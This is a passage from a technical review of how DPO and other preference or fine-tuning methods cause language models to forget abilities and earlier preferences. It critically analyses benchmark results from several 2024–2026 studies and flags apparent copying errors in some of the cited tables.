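Individual preferences had much larger effects than is apparent from the averages. The standard deviation on social sciences is 8.4 points for P-Soups, so at least one of the six models must have scored below about 58% or above about 73%. In the few individual results that Lee and colleagues plot, the literature preference lowered the ScienceQA score considerably, and the academy preference lowered it less. The concise style lowered the MMLU humanities score substantially, and the friendly style had a smaller effect.

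The drop for the concise style fits the earlier argument that a preference for short answers should cause more likelihood displacement. This is weak support, because the informative style would be the natural comparison and a knowledge test doesn't measure displacement.

The alignment results are based on few questions. HHH-Alignment has 59 questions on helpfulness, 58 on harmlessness and 61 on honesty.

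| HHH-Alignment | Before | After DPO on P-Soups | After DPO on DSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 84.7 | 81.4 (6.3) | 82.6 (2.9) |
| Harmless | 89.7 | 87.9 (5.3) | 91.8 (3.6) |
| Honest | 80.3 | 76.0 (4.8) | 80.7 (4.9) |

The 4.3-point drop in honesty after P-Soups looks like the clearest sign of lost alignment, but it could be due to chance. Phi-3-mini got 49 of 61 questions right before customisation, and the six P-Soups versions averaged 46.3. If a typical version missed five questions that the original model got right and gained two others, its score would drop by 4.9 points with a standard error of 4.3, and chance could easily explain that. Averaging over six versions reduces the uncertainty a little, but all six answered the same 61 questions and are compared with the same baseline score.

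Lee and colleagues also report that the friendly style reduced honesty while the academy domain improved it. That is plausible, but a standard deviation of 4.8 points corresponds to only about three questions.

In the same experiment with Gemma-2B, a smaller assistant, the average HHH score fell from 67.4 to 63.9 after training on P-Soups and to 66.1 after training on DSP. ScienceQA fell by about half a point. MMLU fell from 28.8 to 28.0 and 28.3, respectively, but this is weak evidence about forgetting because guessing alone would score 25%.

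### IPO, ORPO and some doubtful numbers

Lee and colleagues trained models on the same ten preferences with IPO, which limits the margin between the chosen and the rejected response, and the results were far worse than with DPO. After training on P-Soups, the IPO models averaged 51.2 on ARC-Challenge with a standard deviation of 24.2, so some preferences did much more damage than others. After training on DSP, the models scored close to chance on nearly every benchmark. They scored 50.9 on PIQA, which has two options per question, 35.5 on SIQA, which has three, and 28 to 30 on the MMLU groups, which have four.

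The IPO models averaged 19.8 on ARC-Challenge, below the roughly 25 expected from random guessing. Some of them were therefore probably not giving valid answers, so the scores don't measure how much knowledge remained. The models still favoured the chosen response on 86.2% of held-out DSP pairs, almost as often as the DPO models, so a developer who checked only this number would have seen nothing wrong.

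The collapse is consistent with the earlier point that bounding the margin between two responses doesn't control the probability of all the others. It doesn't prove that IPO is generally worse than DPO, because the paper describes one training recipe for all methods, and that recipe may not have suited IPO.

ORPO, another method in the comparison, uses no reference model. After training on P-Soups, its models scored 66.6 on PIQA, 61.5 on SIQA, 71.5 on ARC-Challenge and 68.5 on ScienceQA. They lost 10 to 11 points on these tests, compared with 0.3 to 2.3 for DPO. Harmlessness fell to 83.6 and honesty to 74.9. ORPO beat DPO on three of the four MMLU groups, scoring 51.2 on science and engineering, 70.0 on social sciences and 65.1 on other subjects, though the last lead is only 0.3 points. Lee and colleagues see a trade-off between keeping old knowledge, which a reference model helps, and learning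 new knowledge, which it hinders.

ORPO's large losses aren't good evidence for the value of a reference model, because ORPO also has a different training objective from DPO. It combines ordinary SFT on the chosen response with a term that compares the odds of the two responses. The SFT part trains the model to imitate text that other models wrote, which could cause forgetting by itself. The paper doesn't include a run of plain SFT, or of DPO's loss without the reference probabilities, either of which would help to separate the two explanations. ORPO also learned the new preferences less well than DPO, with 84.6% accuracy on held-out P-Soups pairs against 93.2%, so it didn't simply trade old knowledge for new.

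Some numbers in the tables look like copying errors:

- The baseline for Phi-3-mini on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, is 46.0, and DPO seems to raise it to about 69. But 46.0 is also Gemma-2B's baseline on that test. Phi-3-mini's true baseline is unknown, and the gain of 23 points is almost certainly not real.
- DPOP, a variant of DPO, has exactly the same HHH scores and standard deviations after DSP as IPO: 72.9, 74.6 and 68.0. DPOP did well on the knowledge tests, so this row probably belongs to IPO alone.
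- ORPO's knowledge scores after DSP almost repeat its scores after P-Soups, including the standard deviations, although one row covers four preferences and the other six.

The DPO rows show no such duplication except in the CommonsenseQA baseline, but these errors are a reason not to rely much on differences of a point or two.

### Falling probability of the base response

Lee and colleagues also measured how DPO changed the probability of the base responses, which are Phi-3-mini's answers to the training prompts before customisation. They compared the log probabilities of these answers under the policy and the reference model as training went on.

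Early in training on P-Soups, the chosen response quickly gained probability relative to the reference model, then levelled off. The rejected response and the base response both lost probability rapidly. The DSP runs followed the same trend, but the base response lost less probability. Lee and colleagues suggest the base response fell further on P-Soups because responses in that dataset share a subject and differ only in style, so pushing down one style also pushes down the base response.

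The objective itself implies some fall in the probability of the base response. In the running example, that response corresponds to C, which loses three quarters of its probability even at the RLHF optimum.

It is less clear whether the fall causes forgetting. If it did, P-Soups should have damaged the model more than DSP. On the knowledge tests, both datasets did little damage, and about the same amount. On HHH-Alignment, all three averages fell after P-Soups and only helpfulness fell after DSP. This fits the hypothesis, but the differences amount to one to three questions. Lee and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly with a method that keeps the base response's probability high during training.

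### Larger losses on Llama 3.1

The 2025 published version of *Q-Adapter* reports much larger losses. Li and colleagues customised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each DSP domain, also with LoRA. They tested knowledge with MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, mathematics with GSM8K, and reasoning with BBH, a collection of tasks. They also used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The table gives the scores after DPO.

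| Test | Before | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.7 | 62.1 | 59.8 | 62.9 | 62.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.4 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 31.9 | 26.0 |
| GSM8K | 84.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 76.2 |
| BBH | 48.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 46.2 | 45.2 |
| IFEval | 79.2 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

All 20 scores fell, each by more than sampling error can explain. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points, and the smallest loss on it is 4.8 points. GSM8K has 1,319 problems and a standard error of about 1.2 points, and its losses range from 8 to 12 points. IFEval is the smallest test, with 541 prompts and a standard error of about 2 points, but its losses range from 13 to 19 points.

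The average customised model got 26% of GSM8K problems wrong, up from 16%. On the relative scale that Thede and colleagues use, the average loss is moderate on MMLU (9%) and BBH (7%), major on GSM8K (12%) and IFEval (20%), and just over the threshold for catastrophic on MMLU-Pro (21%).

It is unclear from the scores how much of this is lost skill. IFEval measures habit more than knowledge, and a model trained on a talk show host's answers may have stopped following instructions about word counts. For GSM8K, Li and colleagues used flexible extraction, which looks for a number in the answer without requiring a fixed phrase, so an unusual answering style should lower the score less. The model might still have made more mistakes because it wrote out less of its working, as in the earlier example with bare results. Scores on MMLU-Pro and MMLU also fell, so worse instruction-following can't be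 the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues applied SFT and PPO to the same data. The next table gives the average change in points. The PPO column leaves out the business domain, where training went badly wrong.

| Test | DPO | SFT | PPO, three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −5.9 | −4.2 | −3.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | −7.7 | −5.6 | −3.4 |
| GSM8K | −10.5 | −11.5 | −9.4 |
| BBH | −3.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 |
| IFEval | −15.6 | −16.8 | −13.3 |

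Li and colleagues write that SFT did worst because it has no mechanism against forgetting, but their results are less favourable to DPO than this suggests. On MMLU, DPO lost 1.4 to 2.1 points more than SFT in every domain, which is more than sampling error would produce. On GSM8K, DPO did better than SFT by 0.3 to 2.2 points in each domain, which is within sampling error. On IFEval, DPO did 7 points better than SFT after adaptation to business and 6 points worse after adaptation to literature. These error estimates cover only the choice of test questions. Retraining with another random seed could also change the scores, and the table gives only one score for each setting.

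DPO didn't make up for its losses by learning the new preferences better. GPT-4o compared the DPO model's answers with the SFT model's. After a correction for length, the DPO model won 53.9% of comparisons for academy, 52.6% for business, 46.3% for entertainment and 52.6% for literature.

After PPO training on business data, the model scored 10.5 on IFEval and 23.1 on GSM8K, but still 55.2 on MMLU. It had probably lost the ability to write normal answers, since it retained this much knowledge but could hardly follow an instruction or finish a simple calculation. PPO did far worse than DPO on business data, but lost less than DPO on most tests in the other three domains.

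### Coding scores near zero in the 2024 preprint

An earlier version of the paper gave a more favourable picture of DPO. In their 2024 preprint, Li and colleagues customised Llama-3 8B to the DSP domains and used several smaller tests, including HumanEval. Counting how many of HumanEval's 164 problems each model solved makes the results easier to read:

| Method | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature |
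|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before customisation | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| DPO | 83 | 80 | 87 | 89 |
| SFT | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| PPO | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's largest loss is nine problems, or 5.5 points. If the business model failed 15 problems that it used to solve and solved 6 new ones, the standard error would be 2.8 points, so this loss is on the border of what chance can produce. The other three losses are well within that range.

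The results on the 100-question versions of GSM8K and MMLU are just as uncertain. DPO's scores ranged from 37.1 to 47.4 on the GSM8K subset, against 46.8 before customisation, and from 59.5 to 62.8 on the MMLU subset, against 61.5. MathQA, a multiple-choice test of mathematics, has nearly 3,000 questions, so it is more informative. All four DPO models scored lower on it than before customisation, and the drop from 40.7 to 37.1 after business training is larger than sampling error would explain.

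The low HumanEval scores after SFT and PPO are probably due mainly to a change in output format, although Li and colleagues interpret them as evidence that training destroyed the model's ability to program. HumanEval gives the model the start of a Python function and then runs whatever the model writes. An answer that opens with a friendly sentence fails, even if the code after it is correct. DSP consists of conversational prose, so SFT on it teaches the model to begin its answers conversationally.

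The other scores support this explanation. After SFT on entertainment data, the model solved 3 coding problems instead of 89, but its score dropped by only 3 points on the GSM8K subset and rose by 1 on the MMLU subset. Losing nearly all programming skill while keeping mathematics and general knowledge would be strange. PPO's results are not independent evidence, because PPO training started from the SFT model and would have inherited the same fault.

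The preprint includes no failed answers, so it's unclear whether the model lost the skill or only changed its answer format. One could find out by giving the model the first line of a correct solution and letting it continue. Either would be bad for the user, but a changed format is much easier to fix. The published version no longer uses HumanEval, and its SFT models don't collapse on any test.

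The published results deserve more weight than the preprint's because the tests are much larger and the starting model is a stronger assistant. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially solved 84% of GSM8K, while the preprint's model solved 47% of the subset it was tested on, so Llama's score had more room to fall.

### Why the results disagree

Two studies, one by Lee and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, used DPO with LoRA to customise an assistant to DSP and tested it on MMLU. Phi-3-mini's average over the four MMLU groups rose from 57.8 to 58.9, while Llama 3.1's overall score fell from 67.7 to 61.8. The starting models differ and the training settings may too, so one can't attribute the difference in results to a single cause. Phi-3-mini's low baseline may also have hidden a loss, if customisation made the model better at answering multiple-choice questions while it forgot some facts.

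Lee and colleagues found small losses on common-sense questions, but they didn't test mathematics or instruction following, where Llama 3.1 lost the most. Their results are therefore weak evidence that DPO preserves an assistant's other abilities.

All these models date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so current assistants may lose different amounts. Later work supports the finding that forgetting is uneven. According to Bhandari and colleagues, a large study by Harmon and colleagues (2025) found that forgetting after post-training is often moderate and depends on the task and the measure used. Thede and colleagues have since run DPO on seven models with a much broader set of tests.

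### A second round of DPO on a different preference

An assistant may be customised more than once, and the second round can erase what it learned in the first. In an example from the *Q-Adapter* preprint, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with SFT and then DPO on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic conversations that the original DPO experiments also used. They then ran DPO on the harmlessness half.

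| Test | Llama-3 8B | After helpfulness training | After DPO on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 40.7 | 39.1 | 22.6 |
| GSM8K subset | 46.8 | 23.6 | 0.6 |
| MMLU subset | 61.5 | 55.8 | 29.3 |

Guessing gives 20% on MathQA and 25% on MMLU, so the last model had lost most of the ability these tests measure. The 100-question subsets are small, but a fall of 26 points is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4-turbo preferred the new model's answers to the previous model's 67% of the time on harmlessness, but only 7% of the time on helpfulness.

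SFT did similar damage, with 32.4 on the MMLU subset and a 2% win rate on helpfulness. PPO kept more, with 45.6 and 39%. All three methods scored the same 0.0055 on the GSM8K subset, probably because the scoring program accepted none of their answers. That could be another formatting problem, but the drops on the two multiple-choice tests make real damage likely.

In the published version, Li and colleagues repeat this experiment with a Llama 3.1 model. They judge it by win rates against an SFT model and describe DPO's result as less promising than those of the other methods. These win rates can't confirm or refute the collapse on general tests.

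Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, studied the question more systematically. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA and $\beta=0.3$ on one preference and then on another. They did this with four pairs of preferences, in both orders, which makes eight runs. In each round, the reference model was the model at the start of that round. The pairs were:

- helpfulness and harmlessness from HH-RLHF, with up to 9,000 training pairs each;
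- verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, with about 2,000 each;
- helpfulness and harmlessness from PKU-SafeRLHF, where many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, again with up to 9,000 each;
- instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback, with 7,000 each.

Bhandari and colleagues report the share of held-out pairs on which the policy favours the chosen response more strongly than the original assistant did. An unchanged assistant scores 50% by definition. The arrows in the table run from the score after the first round to the score after the second.

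| Dataset and order of training | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0 → 61.4 | 38.1 → 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1 → 55.4 | 41.1 → 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 86.1 → 80.1 | 51.2 → 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 66.0 → 57.0 | 45.3 → 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6 → 95.9 | 51.4 → 58.7 |
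| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3 → 57.4 | 73.5 → 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.1 → 87.8 | 84.3 → 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4 → 84.1 | 85.8 → 87.9 |

In five of the eight runs, the second round undid part of the first. Helpfulness on HH-RLHF fell the most, from 16.1 points above neutral after the first round to 5.4 after harmlessness training. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 2 points, so this loss isn't noise, but the gains of 1.7 and 2.7 points for the first preference on UltraFeedback could be. Bhandari and colleagues used a single random seed, so the exact ranking of the runs is uncertain.

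The effect of the second round of training depended on how the two preferences relate. Instruction following and honesty largely favor the same answers, and training on either one raised the other above 80% before the model had seen any pairs for it. Preferences with a strong signal were also better retained. Harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF stayed at 96% after helpfulness training, but harmlessness on HH-RLHF, whose pairs are less clear-cut, dropped from 67% to 61%.

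The first round also provides evidence about ordinary customisation, since it trains a finished assistant on a single preference. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the model favoured the helpful response more strongly than the original assistant did on only 38.1% of the helpfulness pairs, and on most of the rest it shifted towards the less helpful response. So about 280 steps of DPO were enough to weaken a preference that the training data didn't cover.

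Averages can also hide losses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training doubled the average margin on helpfulness pairs, from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of pairs that favoured the helpful response fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Large gains on a minority of pairs must have outweighed many small losses. In the HH-RLHF run that moved from helpfulness to harmlessness, the pairs on which the model had been most confident lost the most, while the quarter on which it had been least confident hardly changed on average.

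Bhandari and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the gradients of the losses for the old and new preferences. The average cosines were between −0.007 and 0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles. The cosine would be near −1 if the new preference worked directly against the old one. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause and suggest indirect drift instead.

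This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the adapter has 84 million trainable parameters, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are almost always close to right angles. Noise in small-batch gradients also pushes the measured cosine further towards zero. Even slightly opposed gradients could undo part of an earlier preference over hundreds of steps. Both HH-RLHF runs have slightly negative cosines, though from only a few measurements each.

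This study found partial losses, whereas in the preprint helpfulness nearly disappeared after the same change from helpful to harmless data. The models and settings differ, but so does the measurement. Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed responses by their log probabilities, while in the preprint GPT-4-turbo judged answers that the models wrote. In the running example, comparing A with B does not measure how often the policy gives C. A model that had learned to deflect every question could still rank a helpful answer above an unhelpful one, so it would keep its score on the fixed pairs while being useless in conversation. Bhandari and colleagues also ran no tests of general ability, so their results cover how well preferences survive but not what happened to the model's mathematics or knowledge.

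## Does DPO forget less than supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning?

When Li and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 to the DSP domains, DPO reduced the model's general ability about as much as SFT did. A broader study from 2026 found that DPO does far less damage than SFT. There is less evidence on how DPO compares with online reinforcement learning, because researchers have mostly compared reinforcement learning with SFT.

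### CapTrack's comparison of DPO and SFT

Thede and colleagues built CapTrack to detect losses that ordinary knowledge tests miss. It draws on 28 existing benchmarks and sorts abilities into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do under a good prompt, including knowledge, mathematics, code, reasoning, and coping with rephrased questions or other languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, such as which requests it refuses, how much information it gives and how long its answers are.
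- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, for example when it has to produce a fixed format, call a tool, cite a source or keep to an earlier commitment in a conversation.

The experiments used seven models already trained as assistants: Qwen 3 models with 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters, Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion. Each went through one pass of SFT, one pass of DPO, or SFT followed by DPO, with separate runs for law and medicine. The SFT data had 60,000 examples, half from the target domain. The preference data had 126,000 pairs, 40% from the target domain and the rest from general chat, reasoning and coding.

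The average change from the starting model was −2.43% after DPO. The two methods had used different data and settings, so Thede and colleagues also ran DPO with the same number of samples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size as SFT. DPO then lost 2.71% and SFT 12.66%. The appendix describes SFT's loss as "up to" about 12.7%, so the 12.66% may be closer to a worst case than an average, but the gap is large either way.

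The results for individual abilities show where the gap comes from. The table gives losses from the legal runs, averaged within a model family.

| Ability | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −8.2% (Llama) | −1.2% (Llama) |
| Multilingual tests | up to −29.4% (Llama) | about −9% |
| Tool use | −7.2% (Llama) | −5.3% (Qwen) |
| Length of answers | −39.3% (Gemma), −35.8% (Llama), −3.4% (Qwen) | up to −6.7% |

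SFT's average includes some changes that may not be harmful. Shorter answers aren't always a loss. Another large drop came on a test that cuts the question off the end of a long prompt and records whether the model tries to respond or refuses. Gemma's score fell by 54.9% after SFT, but refusing can be sensible when the question is missing. SFT also caused real losses, lowering knowledge and skills scores by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mainly in mathematics and code. DPO largely preserved those scores.

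DPO's multilingual loss of about 9% is much larger than its average loss. The multilingual tests consist of mathematics problems in ten languages and question answering in six, and the loss occurred mainly in Llama and Qwen models. If the preference pairs were mostly in English, a loss like this would be expected, because nothing in DPO's training objective protects performance on prompts that the data don't cover.

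DPO also made the assistants refuse fewer unsafe requests, by 7.1% for Llama and 1.1% for Qwen. The test has only 200 requests, so the Llama drop is at most 14 requests per model on average. For example, a model that refused 160 requests before DPO would refuse about 149 afterward. If it stopped refusing 15 and started refusing 4, the standard error of the change would be about 4 requests, so the Llama drop is probably real, but the Qwen drop could easily be due to chance.

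The narrowness of legal data does not seem to explain these losses. When Thede and colleagues trained on an equally large sample of Tulu 3, a general collection of instructions and preferences, forgetting increased for some abilities and decreased for others, with no consistent advantage for either source.

### Recovery after SFT

Running DPO after SFT reversed some of SFT's damage. Llama's score for following instructions was 13.5% below its original level after SFT, but only 1.7% below it after DPO. The share of important points its answers covered went from 14.1% below the original level to 4.8% above it.

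Such quick recoveries suggest that SFT had changed the model's default behaviour more than its abilities. A pass over preference pairs is unlikely to restore lost knowledge, but it can easily make a model give fuller answers again. Thede and colleagues caution that some of the recovery may be superficial, for instance if the model pads its answers. The general pairs in the preference data may also have helped by exercising the abilities that SFT had weakened.

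The reference model may also matter. The paper describes it as the original assistant, not the model produced by SFT. If this also holds for the runs that apply DPO after SFT, the implicit rewards are not zero when DPO begins. When SFT has made a rejected response more likely relative to the chosen one, DPO starts with a larger weight on that pair than usual, which makes the correction stronger. DPO would then partly undo SFT's drift, at least on preferences that the pairs cover.

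### How much did each method learn?

A method will forget very little if it hardly learns anything, so forgetting is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model improved in the target domains. Thede and colleagues report four tests of this, and the table gives the median result over the seven models. The first three rows show relative change, and the last shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's medical advice to the starting model's.

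| Test | DPO | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | +3.2% | +1.2% | +1.4% |
| HealthAdvice (classifying advice) | +3.1% | +3.6% | +6.1% |
| PubMed Causal (classifying claims) | +4.0% | +34.2% | +26.3% |
| AskDocs (medical advice), win rate | 79% | 30% | 85% |

On LegalBench, DPO improved five of the seven models more than SFT did, so its lower forgetting in the legal runs doesn't seem to come from learning less. But the gains were small, and neither method changed the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by as much as 1%.

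The medical results are harder to compare because each method did best on tests that resembled its own training data. The SFT data included examples of classifying health advice and causal claims, while the preference data contained AskDocs-style pairs. SFT beat DPO on PubMed Causal with all seven models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on that test fell 45% after DPO and rose 34% after SFT. DPO beat SFT just as clearly on AskDocs. Because the models learned different things from each method, the results don't show which method causes less forgetting for the same amount of learning.

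Thede and colleagues report no such results for the matched runs, which weakens their strongest comparison. In the main runs, they set DPO's learning rate to a fifth of SFT's so that the two would perform about equally well in the domain. In the matched runs, they used the same learning rate for both, which doesn't guarantee that both learned equally well. The paper doesn't state what that rate was.

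It is also unclear whether the runs used standard DPO. The paper gives the standard DPO loss, but its settings include an "RPO α" of 0.2, which in common DPO software is the weight of an extra SFT loss on the chosen response. If the runs used this setting, they trained with a combination of DPO and SFT, and the extra loss would have counteracted likelihood displacement.

### SFT at a lower learning rate

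SFT may also look worse than it needs to when researchers choose a poor learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller rate prevents much of the loss of general capabilities, though not always all of it, while the model learns the target domain about as well. They also tried LoRA, a penalty on large weights, model averaging and their own method of reweighting the training loss token by token, but none of these eliminated the trade-off.

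This criticism applies to any comparison that uses one untuned SFT run as its baseline, perhaps including Li and colleagues' comparison on DSP. It applies less to CapTrack, where the SFT learning rate was already low, at $10^{-6}$. A fair test would train models with each method at several learning rates and compare what they forget at the same level of domain performance.

### Forgetting hidden inside a stable score

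All of these comparisons use net changes in score, which can hide how much a model forgets. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, instead count the share $F$ of questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. For tests with $k$ options, they subtract the part that lucky guesses would produce:

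$$F_{\text{true}}=F-\frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, and negative results count as zero. Suppose a model's score on a four-option test falls from 80% to 76% because 10% of its answers change from right to wrong and 6% change from wrong to right. Subtracting the correction, $0.20\times0.24/3=1.6\%$, from the 10% shows that the model has forgotten 8.4% of the questions, about twice the fall in its score.

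A weakness of the method is that Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so even an unchanged model would get some questions right in one run and wrong in the next. They recommend averaging over several runs, but a good baseline would be the number of such reversals between two runs of the same model.

They applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of published models, before and after some stage of training, and counted forgetting of 10% to 20% as moderate. Turning raw models into assistants caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest in culture and general knowledge. It also brought large gains in mathematics. When developers trained finished assistants further on a lot of reasoning data, the results varied widely. Models trained narrowly on code forgot a lot, partly because they answered multiple-choice questions with a number or a piece of Python instead of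 a letter.

Harmon and colleagues don't report DPO separately. Their assistants include Llama 3.1, which went through both SFT and DPO, so either could have caused its forgetting. They also pool SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning data because the two showed similar forgetting. This similarity conflicts with experiments that find a clear advantage for reinforcement learning. But published models differ in size, data and length of training, which could easily hide an effect of the training method.

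### Why online reinforcement learning may forget less than SFT

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is an online method that generates several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there was no KL penalty.

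The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared them at equal performance on the new task, so that a method would not appear to forget less just because it had learned less. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no change on six older benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. SFT matched these gains only with substantial losses on the older benchmarks. When the new task was mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses.

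Shenfeld and colleagues propose that one quantity predicts forgetting under both methods. It is the average KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

This divergence takes its arguments in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty, so it averages over answers the starting model would give. This makes it more sensitive to lost behaviour. If the starting model adds a safety warning to 1% of its answers and the new model does so in only one in a billion, the divergence is about 0.15 nats, compared with 0.01 in the RLHF order.

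Another experiment tested the idea on a small network that could be trained to completion. The network learned to recognise pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. It was then trained further on the digits alone, and the experiment measured how well it still recognised clothing. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning, and explained 96% of the variation ($R^2=0.96$), compared with 71% for the language models.

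A further experiment makes it less likely that this correlation arose simply because longer or more aggressive training increases both quantities. Many labelings of the digits were equally correct, so Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the one closest to the starting model. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the model learned to output than on the training algorithm.

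Equally accurate models can differ in their distance from the starting model. Suppose an assistant answers a question correctly with full working 60% of the time, correctly but tersely 30% of the time, and wrongly 10% of the time. If training removes only the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the others, the model gives full working 67% of the time and terse answers 33% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model, in the order used in RLHF, is 0.11 nats. If the SFT data contain only terse answers, a perfectly trained model always answers tersely and is just as accurate, but its divergence is 1.20 nats.

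Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions closer to the original model because it trains on answers the model already gives. Its reward doesn't favour terse answers over full ones when both are correct. SFT moves the model towards the answers in its training data, even when they differ greatly from the model's own.

### Fresh data or negative examples

Like GRPO, DPO makes bad responses less likely, but it trains on a fixed dataset, whereas GRPO trains on responses the model generates during training. So it matters which of these two features of GRPO protects a model from forgetting.

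Shenfeld and colleagues cite a study by Lai and colleagues (2025) that attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to negative examples. If so, DPO should benefit too, since it also uses them. To test whether negative examples or fresh data explained the advantage, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that used fresh or fixed data, each with and without negative examples. The methods that used fresh data preserved more of the model's old abilities, and a simple one without negative examples had small KL shifts, as GRPO did. On this evidence, fresh data matters most, and DPO lacks it because it trains on fixed data.

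*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to on-policy data. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, caused as little forgetting as GRPO, so GRPO's comparison of answers within a group isn't essential. SFT on answers generated only by the initial model still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers with the current model at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting, as did SFT on data from a reinforcement learning run.

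The KL account does not easily explain the result for the initial model's own answers. If those answers are correct, training on them should lead close to the nearest accurate solution, as in the example above. Perhaps several passes over a finite set of answers make the model favour those wordings over others it would also have given. If so, preference pairs written by the assistant before DPO starts may offer less protection against forgetting than one would hope, because the policy changes during training while the pairs stay the same.

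The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning through the two directions of KL divergence. SFT fits the model to samples from a target distribution, while reinforcement learning evaluates samples from the policy itself. DPO doesn't match either description well. It uses samples from a dataset, as SFT does, but its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of two responses and doesn't require the model to reproduce either.

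### Other measurements of KL drift

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, compare SFT, GRPO and their own method, Group Fine-Tuning, without a DPO baseline. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Test | SFT | GRPO | GFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS (word problems) | −4.1 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | −7.6 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| MMLU, science and technology | −6.0 | −1.6 | +2.9 |

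SFT also lowered this model's scores on five of six tests of the mathematics it was meant to learn, so the loss of old abilities didn't come with a gain in new ones. The run went badly, and the losses in the table are larger than competent SFT would cause.

In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gan and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the starting model on the training data. SFT produced the largest divergence, while GRPO and GFT stayed close to the starting model. This agrees with *RL's Razor*, although the KL measurements and the forgetting scores come from different models.

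The GFT result is relevant to DPO because half of GFT's responses are off-policy. Each group of eight contains one reference solution, three answers from a larger model and four from the model itself. A model can evidently stay close to its starting point without training only on its own responses. But GFT also shrinks updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. DPO has no such limit and can keep lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already rare.

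Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured the loss of alignment. They trained a Mistral model and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to respond safely, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K across a wide range of settings. Both safety and helpfulness fell as the KL divergence grew, though larger models lost less. Most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness nearly collapsed around that point. A divergence of 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over a 100-token answer, far more than the divergences in this report's three-response example.

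Their remedy, FRPO, acts before customisation. It trains the original assistant so that its reward stays high for every policy within a certain KL divergence $\rho$, which for small $\rho$ approximately means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\sqrt{2\rho\,\operatorname{Var}(r)}$$

The second term penalises inconsistent behaviour. In the worst case, a drift of 0.02 nats can lower a 99% refusal rate to about 96%, but an 80% rate to about 72%. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety under later SFT and reinforcement learning. But only the assistant's original developer can use FRPO, so it doesn't help someone customising a finished model.

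### DPO against online reinforcement learning

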